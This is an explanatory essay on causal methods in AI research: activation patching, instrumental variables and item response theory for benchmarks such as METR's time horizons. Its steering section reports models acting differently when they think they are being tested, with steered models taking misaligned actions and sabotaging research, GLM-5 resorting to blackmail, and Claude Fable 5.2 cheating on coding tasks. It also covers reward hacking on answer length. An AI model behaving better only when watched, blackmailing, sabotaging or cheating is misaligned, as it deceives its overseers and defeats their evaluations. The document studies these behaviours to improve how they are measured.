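Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each component adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, so information can always travel around any one component. Later layers then respond to the total in a nonlinear way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C,

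where δ_M is how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, δ_B is how far everything that bypasses it moves, and C is the largest curvature of the later computation over the range involved. If the output were simply the square of a one-dimensional total, for example, the interaction would be exactly 2δ_Mδ_B. Very similar prompts therefore produce small interactions.

To see how much this matters, the researchers ranked every attention head by its noising effect and again by its denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In one task, indirect object identification, the model might read that Mary and John went to a store and that John then gave a drink to somebody, and it has to supply the missing name, "Mary".

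| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object identification | New names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification | New names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

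The first two results help explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction between heads and the rest of the model. Their prompts for that experiment differed by a single pronoun.

Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, because they then know the right answer. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component. The compiler stores each variable separately, so the effects of different components usually add up. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models and still mislead researchers about a real one.

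### Why removing the interaction doesn't help

Denoising gives an effect free of interaction, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether switching to it would fix the problem. They used the best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a set of 26 heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found for indirect object identification. They measured effects on the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

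Some of these heads, called Name Movers, copy the right name into the answer. Noising understates their effects. The strongest has a pure indirect effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294. It ranks first by pure indirect effect but twelfth by noising effect. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers drop from 4th–12th place to 15th–128th. Wang and colleagues had found the backups only by disabling whole groups of heads.

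Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. Nine heads help the model detect that a name has appeared twice. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one does under denoising. When researchers restore one of these heads in a prompt without a repeated name, the heads that would use its output are still working from the corrupted prompt, so the restoration has little effect. The drug and the protein interact in the same way, since neither has an effect without the other.

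Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. They take this advice from epidemiology, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that researchers often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance when it can be clinically informative. Similarly, a negative interaction can indicate redundancy in a network, and a positive one can indicate heads that depend on each other.

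But a head's interaction doesn't show which other heads are responsible for it. Three of the four backup heads have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working, so their negative interactions must come from something else. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the model's score by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from corrupting only the 26 in the circuit, because the other heads push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone. Measuring every interaction within the circuit would require running the model on each of the roughly 67 million subsets of its 26 heads.

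### What one component at a time can miss

Most patching studies change one component at a time. In the workshop paper *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) asked which interactions such a study could never detect. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in the activations of two components, and the second responds linearly to the first. The polynomial has 10 coefficients, but patching one component at a time determines only 7 combinations of them, however many values the researchers try. With five components in a similar arrangement, it determines only 16 combinations of 56 coefficients. Statisticians call two hypotheses *aliased* if they make the same predictions under every condition in an experiment, and have long studied how to design experiments that avoid this.

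Real networks don't fit this idealised picture exactly. In 185 runs on three language models, patching one component at a time always picked up some trace of an interaction of this kind. But in 171 of those runs, the mean-square signal from the interaction that Kadu and colleagues expected was more than ten times as large when they patched both components together as when they patched one at a time.

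They also proposed a direct test. Researchers run the model with neither component changed, with each changed while the other is held fixed, and with both changed, then combine the four outputs using the signs in the interaction formula. Kadu and colleagues used this test to check whether a Name Mover's effect stays the same when an earlier head in the circuit changes. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change, but a comparison with control heads was inconclusive, and the researchers describe the result as exploratory.

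This is compatible with the interaction of −2.281 for a Name Mover, because a component can be almost independent of each of its neighbours separately and still depend heavily on all of them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues switched the whole prompt, which changed everything around the Name Mover, while Kadu and colleagues changed one other head.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Many of the field's popular methods, including some causal ones, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

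The paper's basic remedy is to apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and count how many of them score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1),

so if none of 100 random copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper tries this on *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, a language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. Much of the information was already in the words, and it survived a trip through random layers.

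Vig and colleagues had included a control of this kind in 2020. Substitutions such as changing "nurse" to "man" had an average effect of 112.28 in trained GPT-2 small, compared with 0.12 in a version with random weights.

A random network doesn't help when a trained one contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. In the paper's example, a version of the backup circuit, two components each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking that the behaviour survives. Each component passes this test alone, and the two also pass together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between the two single-component circuits.

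Another intervention shows that the circuit must include both components. If researchers set the first component to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only the second component predicts 0. Setting the second component to 1 instead rules out a circuit containing only the first. Choosing the right intervention is easy with two components, but nobody has a general way to do it for a large network, where backups may become active only in certain contexts.

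This limits what researchers can conclude even from a flawless patching experiment. The effect of patching a component has one correct value, which anyone with the model can compute. That value doesn't establish that the component is the only place where the model does something, because another component might be sufficient too.

### Borrowed definitions, forgotten conditions

Researchers borrowed activation patching from causal mediation analysis and then renamed some of the concepts. They credited the field for the definition of an indirect effect, but many of them stopped asking which indirect effect they were measuring. Robins and Greenland had distinguished two in 1992, and Vig and colleagues had checked for interactions in 2020. When noising became the usual way to rank components, researchers generally didn't repeat that check. The resulting errors could matter for safety, because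 a developer who disables the component behind a harmful behaviour may discover that a backup component now produces it.

The gain is unusually large because working with a network removes the main obstacle epidemiologists face. To estimate what would happen to a patient who took the aspirin but not the drug, epidemiologists need assumptions they can't fully test. Interpretability researchers can get the equivalent result by running the model once more. With enough computing time, they can also measure interactions among whole groups of components.

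## Instrumental variables

Interpretability researchers can set a network's component to any value, but few causes are so easy to control. An economist can't set the price of flaxseed, and a developer can't simply switch off a chatbot's belief that it is being tested. Researchers can instead use an *instrumental variable*, or instrument, which is a source of variation that shifts the cause, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that cause. The idea dates from 1928. AI researchers now use it too, and some rely on the same conditions in safety experiments without mentioning them.

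### From flaxseed to a formula

To study American tariffs on oils and fats, the economist Philip Wright needed to know how much less people would buy if a tariff raised prices. He couldn't read this directly from sales records, because price and quantity rise together when demand grows but move in opposite directions when supply changes, and the records mix the two. In an appendix to *The Tariff on Animal and Vegetable Oils* (1928), Wright used something that shifts only supply. Bad growing weather makes flaxseed scarce and expensive, but it hardly affects how much people want at a given price. If a poor season raises the price by 10% and lowers sales by 5%, buyers cut their purchases by about half a percent for each 1% rise in price.

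To put this in general terms, let X be the cause, Y the outcome and Z the instrument. Write Y = bX + U, where b is the effect of X and U is everything else that affects Y. Then

Cov(Z, Y) = b Cov(Z, X) + Cov(Z, U).

A valid instrument meets three conditions:

- *relevance*: Z shifts X, so Cov(Z, X) isn't zero
- *independence*: Z is unrelated to the confounders
- *exclusion*: Z affects Y only through X

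The last two conditions make Cov(Z, U) zero, so b = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X), which is the ratio estimator. An ordinary regression of Y on X instead gives b + Cov(X, U) / Var(X). The online notebook *Instrumental Variables* (2021) points out that this result can be arbitrarily far from b.

Relevance is easy to check in the data, but exclusion usually has to rest on an argument, which gets harder to make as people find new uses for an instrument. A paper by Jonathan Mellon, recommended in the notebook, lists 176 potential violations of exclusion in studies that use the weather. For instance, if rain affects election turnout, a study of rain's effect on something else has to rule out turnout as a route.

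### Whom the estimate describes

Suppose a company encourages a random half of its staff to use an AI tool. In the encouraged half, 80% use the tool, compared with 30% in the other half, and work scores average 5 points higher. The ratio estimator gives 5 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 10 points.

Of the staff, 30% would use the tool anyway, 20% would never use it, and 50% would use it only if encouraged. Encouragement makes no difference to the first two groups, so the average gain of 5 points across all staff comes from the third group, whose work must improve by 10 points on average. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist published this result in 1994 and called the average effect on this group the *local average treatment effect* (LATE). People who respond to the instrument, which here is the encouragement, are called *compliers*.

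The result needs a fourth condition, *monotonicity*, which means that nobody does the opposite of what the instrument encourages. Suppose 60% of the staff take up the tool when encouraged and gain 10 points, while 10% would have used it but stop because they dislike being pushed, and lose 20 points. Encouragement then raises use by 50 percentage points and the average score by 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 4 points. The ratio is 4 / 0.5 = 8, which is lower than the tool's effect in either group.

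Even when all four conditions hold, the estimate gives no information about the tool's effect on people who would never use it. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet, 2025) reviewed 309 studies from leading journals. Of those that estimated a LATE, 61% made claims suggesting that they had estimated something else, such as the average effect on everyone. The difference can be large. In one study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, enrolment raised the share of compliers who saw a primary care doctor by 19 percentage points, but the average effect on all participants could have been anything from −29 to +42 points.

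### Two possible reinventions

*Least-squares temporal-difference learning*, which Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto published in 1996, estimates how much future reward to expect from each state. Suppose that the value of a state is θx, where x is some measured feature of the state, and that β is the discount factor. A state's value should equal its reward r plus β times the expected value of the next state. One could therefore estimate θ by regressing r on x − βx′, where x′ is the feature of the next state. But x′ is partly random, and the same randomness ends up in the regression's error term, so the estimate is biased. The current feature x comes before that randomness and is unrelated to it, which makes it a valid instrument. The ratio estimator is

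θ = Σ xr / Σ x(x − βx′),

and this is exactly Bradtke and Barto's method for a single feature. They derived it as an instrumental-variable method, which control engineers already used, so it is an open borrowing.

*Invariant risk minimisation*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is more distantly related to instrumental variables. It trains on data from several environments and looks for features that support the same best predictor in all of them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) gives an example with chest X-rays. One hospital takes its sharpest images mainly of high-risk patients, so sharpness predicts pneumonia there but not at another hospital. A method that requires the same predictor to work at both hospitals should ignore sharpness and use anatomy.

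The economist Trygve Haavelmo had described the underlying idea in 1944. One can measure precisely how a car's speed depends on its throttle, but the relation changes with the road or the engine. Haavelmo called relations that hold despite such changes *autonomous*. Arjovsky's group built on 2016 work by the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, so this was also not an independent reinvention.

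Invariance also can't replace an instrument. If a hidden confounder affects both X and Y, the true effect b isn't the best predictor in any environment, and invariant risk minimisation will reject it. *Anchor regression*, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed at about the same time, connects the two ideas. It splits the prediction error into the part the environment explains and the rest, and multiplies the penalty on the first part by γ. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression, and as γ grows the result approaches the instrumental-variable estimate.

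Fokoué's simulations show why invariant features are worth finding. When colour predicted the right label in training but the wrong one afterwards, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 14%, while one that used only shape stayed near 85%. But the second classifier had been given the right feature, so the simulations don't test whether invariant risk minimisation can find it.

### Learning from a pilot in the wind

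The clearest use of instruments in AI is in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. Suppose a drone is off course, and at each step the pilot tries to correct half of the error. Each gust of wind adds the same random push to two successive movements. A system that regresses the recorded movements on the drone's position will learn to correct only a quarter of the error, because a gust that has just blown the drone to the right also pushes it right during the next movement, which makes the pilot's correction look weaker than it was.

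In 2022, Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed using the previous position as an instrument. It helps predict the current position, but it comes before any gust that affects the current movement. In the example, the ratio estimator gives the correct −0.5. But if each gust affects three movements instead of two, the previous position is no longer independent of the wind, and the estimate is −0.34. The position two steps back would still be a valid instrument.

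*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that Swamy's methods did much worse in simulations when the noise lasted for three actions. The paper therefore introduced a test for choosing how far back to look for an instrument. The test fits a policy with a candidate instrument and checks whether the remaining errors are independent of that candidate. With enough demonstrations, it picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in a simulated moon landing and about 90% of the time in two walking and running tasks.

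The test can't work if everything is linear and the noise is Gaussian. The ratio estimator sets b so that the errors are uncorrelated with the instrument, and for Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so every candidate passes, including the one that gives −0.34. Zeng and colleagues prove this and also show that the test can detect a bad instrument when some of the noise isn't Gaussian.

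*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the whole history up to a cutoff as the instrument. The history also helps the system infer things the expert knew but nobody recorded, such as seasonal demand for airline tickets. In a simulated ticket-pricing task, ordinary imitation did little better than acting at random, while the paper's method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because older history predicts the present less well. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method did about as well as a version of Swamy's. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers generally can't verify how long the noise lasts.

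These researchers borrow openly. Zeng and colleagues cite Wright for the three conditions, and Shao and colleagues call the mathematical problem well studied in econometrics. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) poses Wright's problem with airline tickets instead of oils and fats. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so a system might wrongly learn that high prices cause high sales. Shao proposes using the price of fuel as the instrument, which affects fares but supposedly not the demand for flights. That assumption is debatable, since expensive fuel might persuade some drivers to fly.

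### An instrument against reward hacking?

Users' objectives can confound preference data, and so can an answer's length and format. A chatbot may then learn to write long, heavily formatted answers that the reward model scores higher than people would, which is called *reward hacking*. Fokoué proposes using an instrument to prevent this. The cause is the answer's quality, the outcome is how much people like the answer, and the instrument is a randomly assigned template that sets the answer's format independently of its content.

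Random assignment satisfies independence, but relevance and exclusion are doubtful. If the template leaves the content unchanged, it doesn't change quality, so it isn't relevant. It does change the format, and people may prefer one format to another, in which case exclusion fails too. The ratio would divide the effect of format by a number close to zero. The same experiment could be used to estimate directly how much format alone changes people's ratings.

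Nobody has tested the proposal in the paper. Fokoué's simulation of reward hacking has no template or language model. It uses *double machine learning*, a method that adjusts for measured confounders with flexible regressions. In the simulation, people care only about content. The reward model receives a noisy measure of content and the answer's length, and a hidden variable makes the better answers longer. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 when it should be zero. Fokoué reports that double machine learning brings the weight to about zero, although the method normally requires data on every confounder.

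A content score from another grader would work well as an instrument in this simulation, unlike the instrument Fokoué proposes. Length gets a weight because it contains information about content that the noisy measure misses. If the two graders' errors were independent, using one score as an instrument for the other would bring the weight on length to zero. Econometricians have long used repeated measurements in this way. The method would fail if both graders were biased towards long answers, which is a real possibility with AI graders.

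### Steering a model's belief

Chatbots increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving hardly any estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

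Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an earlier attempt to answer this question with *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to a network's activations while it runs. Researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed related to being tested. One was the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its activations on "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model in the opposite direction to suppress its awareness of being tested.

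| Evaluation | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first evaluation, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but most of them raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or left it unchanged. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random vectors of the same size, taken from the same source as most of the other vectors. These reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions.

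The control is useful but small. Ten random vectors can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, for any single steering vector, by the rule for comparing a network with randomised copies. The four vectors computed from pairs of prompts had different sizes, so the random vectors weren't a matched control for them.

Steering with certain vectors caused some misaligned actions, and that conclusion needs no instrument. But Anthropic also concluded that the model's good behaviour was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness", and wrote in June 2026 that this awareness had shown "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5. Both claims are about the effect of a belief. Inferring that effect from the effect of steering means treating steering as an instrument, which is valid only if steering affects behaviour solely through the belief (the exclusion restriction).

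Suppose steering lowers the share of runs in which the model believes it is being tested from 90% to 40%, and the rate of misaligned actions rises from 0% to 8%.

- If steering works only through the belief, the ratio is 8 / 0.5 = 16. Losing the belief raises misaligned actions by 16 percentage points in the runs where steering removes it.
- If the vector also weakens the model's ethical reasoning directly, and this accounts for 6 of the 8 points, the belief accounts for the other 2. Its effect is 2 / 0.5 = 4 points.
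- If the vector also makes the model more cautious, and this prevents misaligned actions in 4% of runs, the effect of the belief is 12 / 0.5 = 24 points.

The data are identical in all three cases.

### Does steering have only one route?

Anthropic's researchers recognised the problem, though they didn't call it exclusion. They wrote that their vectors might "bundle" awareness with alignment, and that steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. They considered bundling less likely because neither the prompts nor the vectors' labels referred to good or bad behaviour. The random vectors show that not all steering causes misaligned actions, but they don't show that these particular vectors affect actions only through the belief.

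Later work casts doubt on whether a vector's apparent meaning predicts its effect. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. According to an AI-generated news summary, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a vector computed from sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf prevented it and made the model say more often that it was in a test. So the book vector may also have worked partly by changing that awareness. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect.

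Researchers have also split such vectors into components. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the difference between test and deployment into one component for recognising the situation and another for choosing an action. Steering with the second would affect the action without going through the model's belief about whether it is being tested. In *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a vector for automated grading overlapped about equally with two separate contrasts, machine versus human graders and correctness versus quality. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as an identification problem and argues that the data don't determine a unique steering vector. Models might also react to the steering itself. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to notice steering, and the best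 one detected 95.5% of cases.

A better check is to steer a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* does this with a model trained to use Python type hints, a kind of code annotation, only when it is being evaluated. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed. This is good evidence that the method works in this model, but a belief that researchers trained into a model may be easier to isolate than one that arose on its own.

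Researchers can also change the belief with words. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line resembles the company's encouragement to use an AI tool, and it avoids tampering with the network. Exclusion is still uncertain, because the line might also remind the model that its conduct matters, whether or not it believes the claim about a benchmark.

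Exclusion matters most when an instrument is *weak*, meaning that it hardly changes the cause. If steering changed the belief in only 10% of runs, a direct effect of 1 point on the outcome would bias the estimate by 10 points. Weak instruments also make estimates noisy. Steering may be a weak instrument in practice, because the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it reduced how often that model mentioned tests but had little effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. Counting mentions would then overstate how much steering had changed the belief.

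### Late borrowing and a missing condition

None of these cases is a documented reinvention of instrumental variables without credit. Bradtke and Barto borrowed the method in 1996. Researchers working on confounded imitation borrowed it openly more than 90 years after Wright, then extended it with new instruments and tests. Steering experiments have the structure of an instrumental-variable study, but the researchers running them weren't trying to build an estimator, so they haven't rediscovered one.

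The main thing lost in the rediscovery is the habit of naming the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. Anthropic reported how much steering changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's actions and its remarks about tests, but not how much it changed the model's belief that it was being tested. Without that number, nobody can compute the belief's effect, even if exclusion holds. Econometricians would also ask which runs the estimate describes, since steering may fail to remove the belief in the runs where the belief is strongest.

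AI developers can identify individual compliers by running the same prompt with and without steering and seeing which answers change. Economists can't, because they observe each person either with the encouragement or without it, but not both.

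## AI benchmarks and item response theory

Many AI developers have promised to add safeguards as their systems reach certain levels of ability, which requires measuring that ability. The usual method is to give an AI a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and report the percentage it gets right. But that percentage depends as much on the questions as on the AI answering them. Psychometricians developed item response theory (IRT) to separate these effects, and two of the best-known measures of AI progress now build on it.

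### From percentages to abilities

Suppose one AI scores 70% on an easy benchmark and another scores 50% on a hard one. To compare them, one needs to know how much harder the second benchmark is. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for such problems in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale, and the probability of a right answer is

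P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a test-taker competing against a question. If every easy question has difficulty −1 and every hard one has difficulty 1, the first AI, which got 70% of the easy questions right, has ability −1 + log(0.7/0.3) = −0.15. The second, which got 50% of the hard ones right, has ability 1, so it is more able despite its lower percentage. The difficulties and abilities can be estimated from the same data, as long as some AIs have taken both benchmarks.

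When all test-takers answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their percentage scores, because the number of right answers contains all the information the answers give about ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives this as one reason for the model's special status.

Allan Birnbaum's version, which appeared in a 1968 book by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, can change the ranking. It gives each question a *discrimination* a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

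P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Let yᵢ be 1 if the answer to question i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The log of the probability of a test-taker's whole set of answers is then

θ Σ aᵢyᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢyᵢ − Σ log(1 + exp(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))).

Only the first term contains both the ability and the answers, so once the questions' properties are known, the answers affect the estimated ability only through Σ aᵢyᵢ, a score that weights each question by its discrimination. Suppose five questions have a discrimination of 2 and five have 0.5. An AI that gets only the first five right has a weighted score of 10, and one that gets only the other five right has 2.5, although both answer half the questions correctly.

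The same model shows which questions are worth asking. The information a question provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. A question with a 95% chance of a right answer provides about a fifth as much. Computerised exams use this to match questions to each candidate, and AI researchers use it to shorten benchmarks.

John Lalor and colleagues applied IRT to language-processing systems in 2016. In 2019 they estimated the difficulty of questions from machines' answers instead of people's, according to *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026). Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues showed in 2024 that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate an AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with more than 14,000 questions. A 2025 method called Fluid Benchmarking picks questions adaptively, as some computerised exams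 do.

However, IRT doesn't supply a unit. As with rewards inferred from comparisons, adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination.

### Difficulty in minutes

Educational testers had already given such a scale a practical meaning. The Lexile Framework, which Nguyen and Fithian cite as a precedent for METR's work, puts readers and texts on one scale and estimates a text's difficulty from features such as sentence length. A reader whose score matches a book's should understand about 75% of it.

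METR did something similar with time. It paid skilled people to attempt tasks such as picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) and speeding up a trading program by writing code for a graphics chip (8 hours). A task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then fits this curve to each AI's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

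The time horizon is h, because when t = h the exponent is zero and the AI has a 50% chance of success. The formula corresponds to Birnbaum's as follows.

| | Item response theory | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | θ, estimated | log₂ h, estimated |
| Difficulty | b, estimated from the answers | log₂ t, measured by timing people |
| Slope | a, one for each question | β, one for each AI |
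| Fitting | all test-takers together | each AI separately |

Suppose an AI's log-odds of success, log(P/(1 − P)), are 4 − 0.8 log₂ t, where t is the task's length in minutes. The log-odds are 4 for a one-minute task and fall by 0.8 each time the length doubles.

- At 50% success the log-odds are 0, so log₂ t = 4/0.8 = 5 and the horizon is 32 minutes.
- At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and log 4 = 1.39. So log₂ t = (4 − 1.39)/0.8 = 3.27, and the horizon is about 10 minutes.

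The AIs in METR's first study had somewhat flatter curves than this, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* credits IRT and, in an appendix, compares METR's formula with IRT's term by term. METR's version has fewer parameters and gives results directly in minutes, and one AI's horizon doesn't depend on which other AIs took the test. But METR gave up IRT's tools for designing tests, including the information formula.

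Measuring difficulty in advance also avoids the problem of having too few test-takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that the precision of estimated difficulties depends mainly on the number of test-takers. AI researchers often have only tens or hundreds, and running the same AI again doesn't add another test-taker. METR's first study had 170 tasks and only 16 AIs.

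The time horizon still depends on whose completion times METR uses. On a few issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times better, so a horizon reflects how long the work takes someone skilled but new to the project. METR also computed a horizon of only about an hour and a half for its human workers, who could spend up to eight hours on a task. It considers this figure artificially low because its payments encouraged people to guess or give up early.

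### Are equally long tasks equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, comparing two other models with a baseline version of METR's formula. The baseline used the same slope for every AI, which predicted better than separate slopes on nearly every measure.

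The first replaces the straight line with a *spline* f, a smooth curve that can bend but never falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds that AI j succeeds are

αⱼ − β f(log₂ t),

where αⱼ is the AI's ability. The second is an *explanatory IRT* model, which treats difficulty as a latent variable again but uses human time to help explain it:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect.

Two tasks of the same length can now differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family can resemble each other. For example, one of METR's 79 families consists of making crosswords of different sizes.

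To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian set aside a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing tasks. If they had set aside individual tasks instead, a model could have learned about a large crossword from a small one in the same family. Both new models scored better on average than the baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the difference was inconclusive for most individual AIs.

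The improvement is largest there because the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If it were perfectly flat, an AI with an even chance of completing 2-minute tasks would have the same chance on 30-minute tasks, and a tiny improvement could raise its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise.

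Repeated runs also reveal differences between tasks of the same length. METR usually had each AI attempt a task several times. If the runs were independent and the baseline's success rates were right, an AI's runs on a task would all have had the same outcome about 60% of the time. They did 83% of the time. An AI with a 50% success rate at some length often succeeds consistently on about half of those tasks and fails consistently on the rest. Repeated runs therefore add less information than independent runs would, which researchers can also account for with clustered standard errors.

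These differences matter more for the 80% horizon. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, but half of the tasks of that length are easier by 2 on the log-odds scale and half are harder by 2. It then has a 97% chance on the easier tasks and a 35% chance on the harder ones, so its chance on a randomly chosen task is only 66%. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) used an IRT model to argue that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long for this reason.

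That conclusion is probably too strong. METR's researchers replied that their curve already averages over all the tasks of a given length, and Moss accepted that METR hadn't computed the horizon for a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason for the disagreement is that some task lengths are only estimates, and Moss's model counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

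### Does the growth trend survive?

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. None of their models uses the AIs' release dates, so the models don't assume the trend. They found that the abilities αⱼ from their explanatory model, after rescaling, nearly reproduce METR's curve (R² = 0.996) and match it more closely than the same model's time horizons do. METR's chart is thus a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are doubtful.

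The meaning of particular steps does change. Some of the new horizons for AIs in the 2–15 minute range fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The relationship also may not stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than those METR has now. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise quickly without much growth in ability, while a steep one would make them rise slowly even if ability grew a lot.

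Forecasts are also uncertain because different growth curves can fit the same past data. Moss's analysis projected a one-month horizon in September 2028 under steady exponential growth and in November 2027 under accelerating growth, but Moss could not determine from the data which curve was right.

METR's tasks have also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that spring, the estimated time horizon was above 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR gives no precise estimates in that range. Estimates near the top are also sensitive to small modelling choices. Correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent AIs' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected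 those of earlier AIs less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Under the information formula, a task that an AI has a 99% chance of completing provides about 4% as much information as one it has a 50% chance of completing. Adding more short tasks would hardly help, and long ones are expensive to time.

### Human time outside software

A horizon's usefulness as a measure of ability depends on its *construct validity*, or whether it measures what people take it to measure. The tasks have to represent the work people care about, and their lengths have to predict how hard they are for AIs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises human time as a "common currency" for very different tasks, but notes that AIs can quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time.

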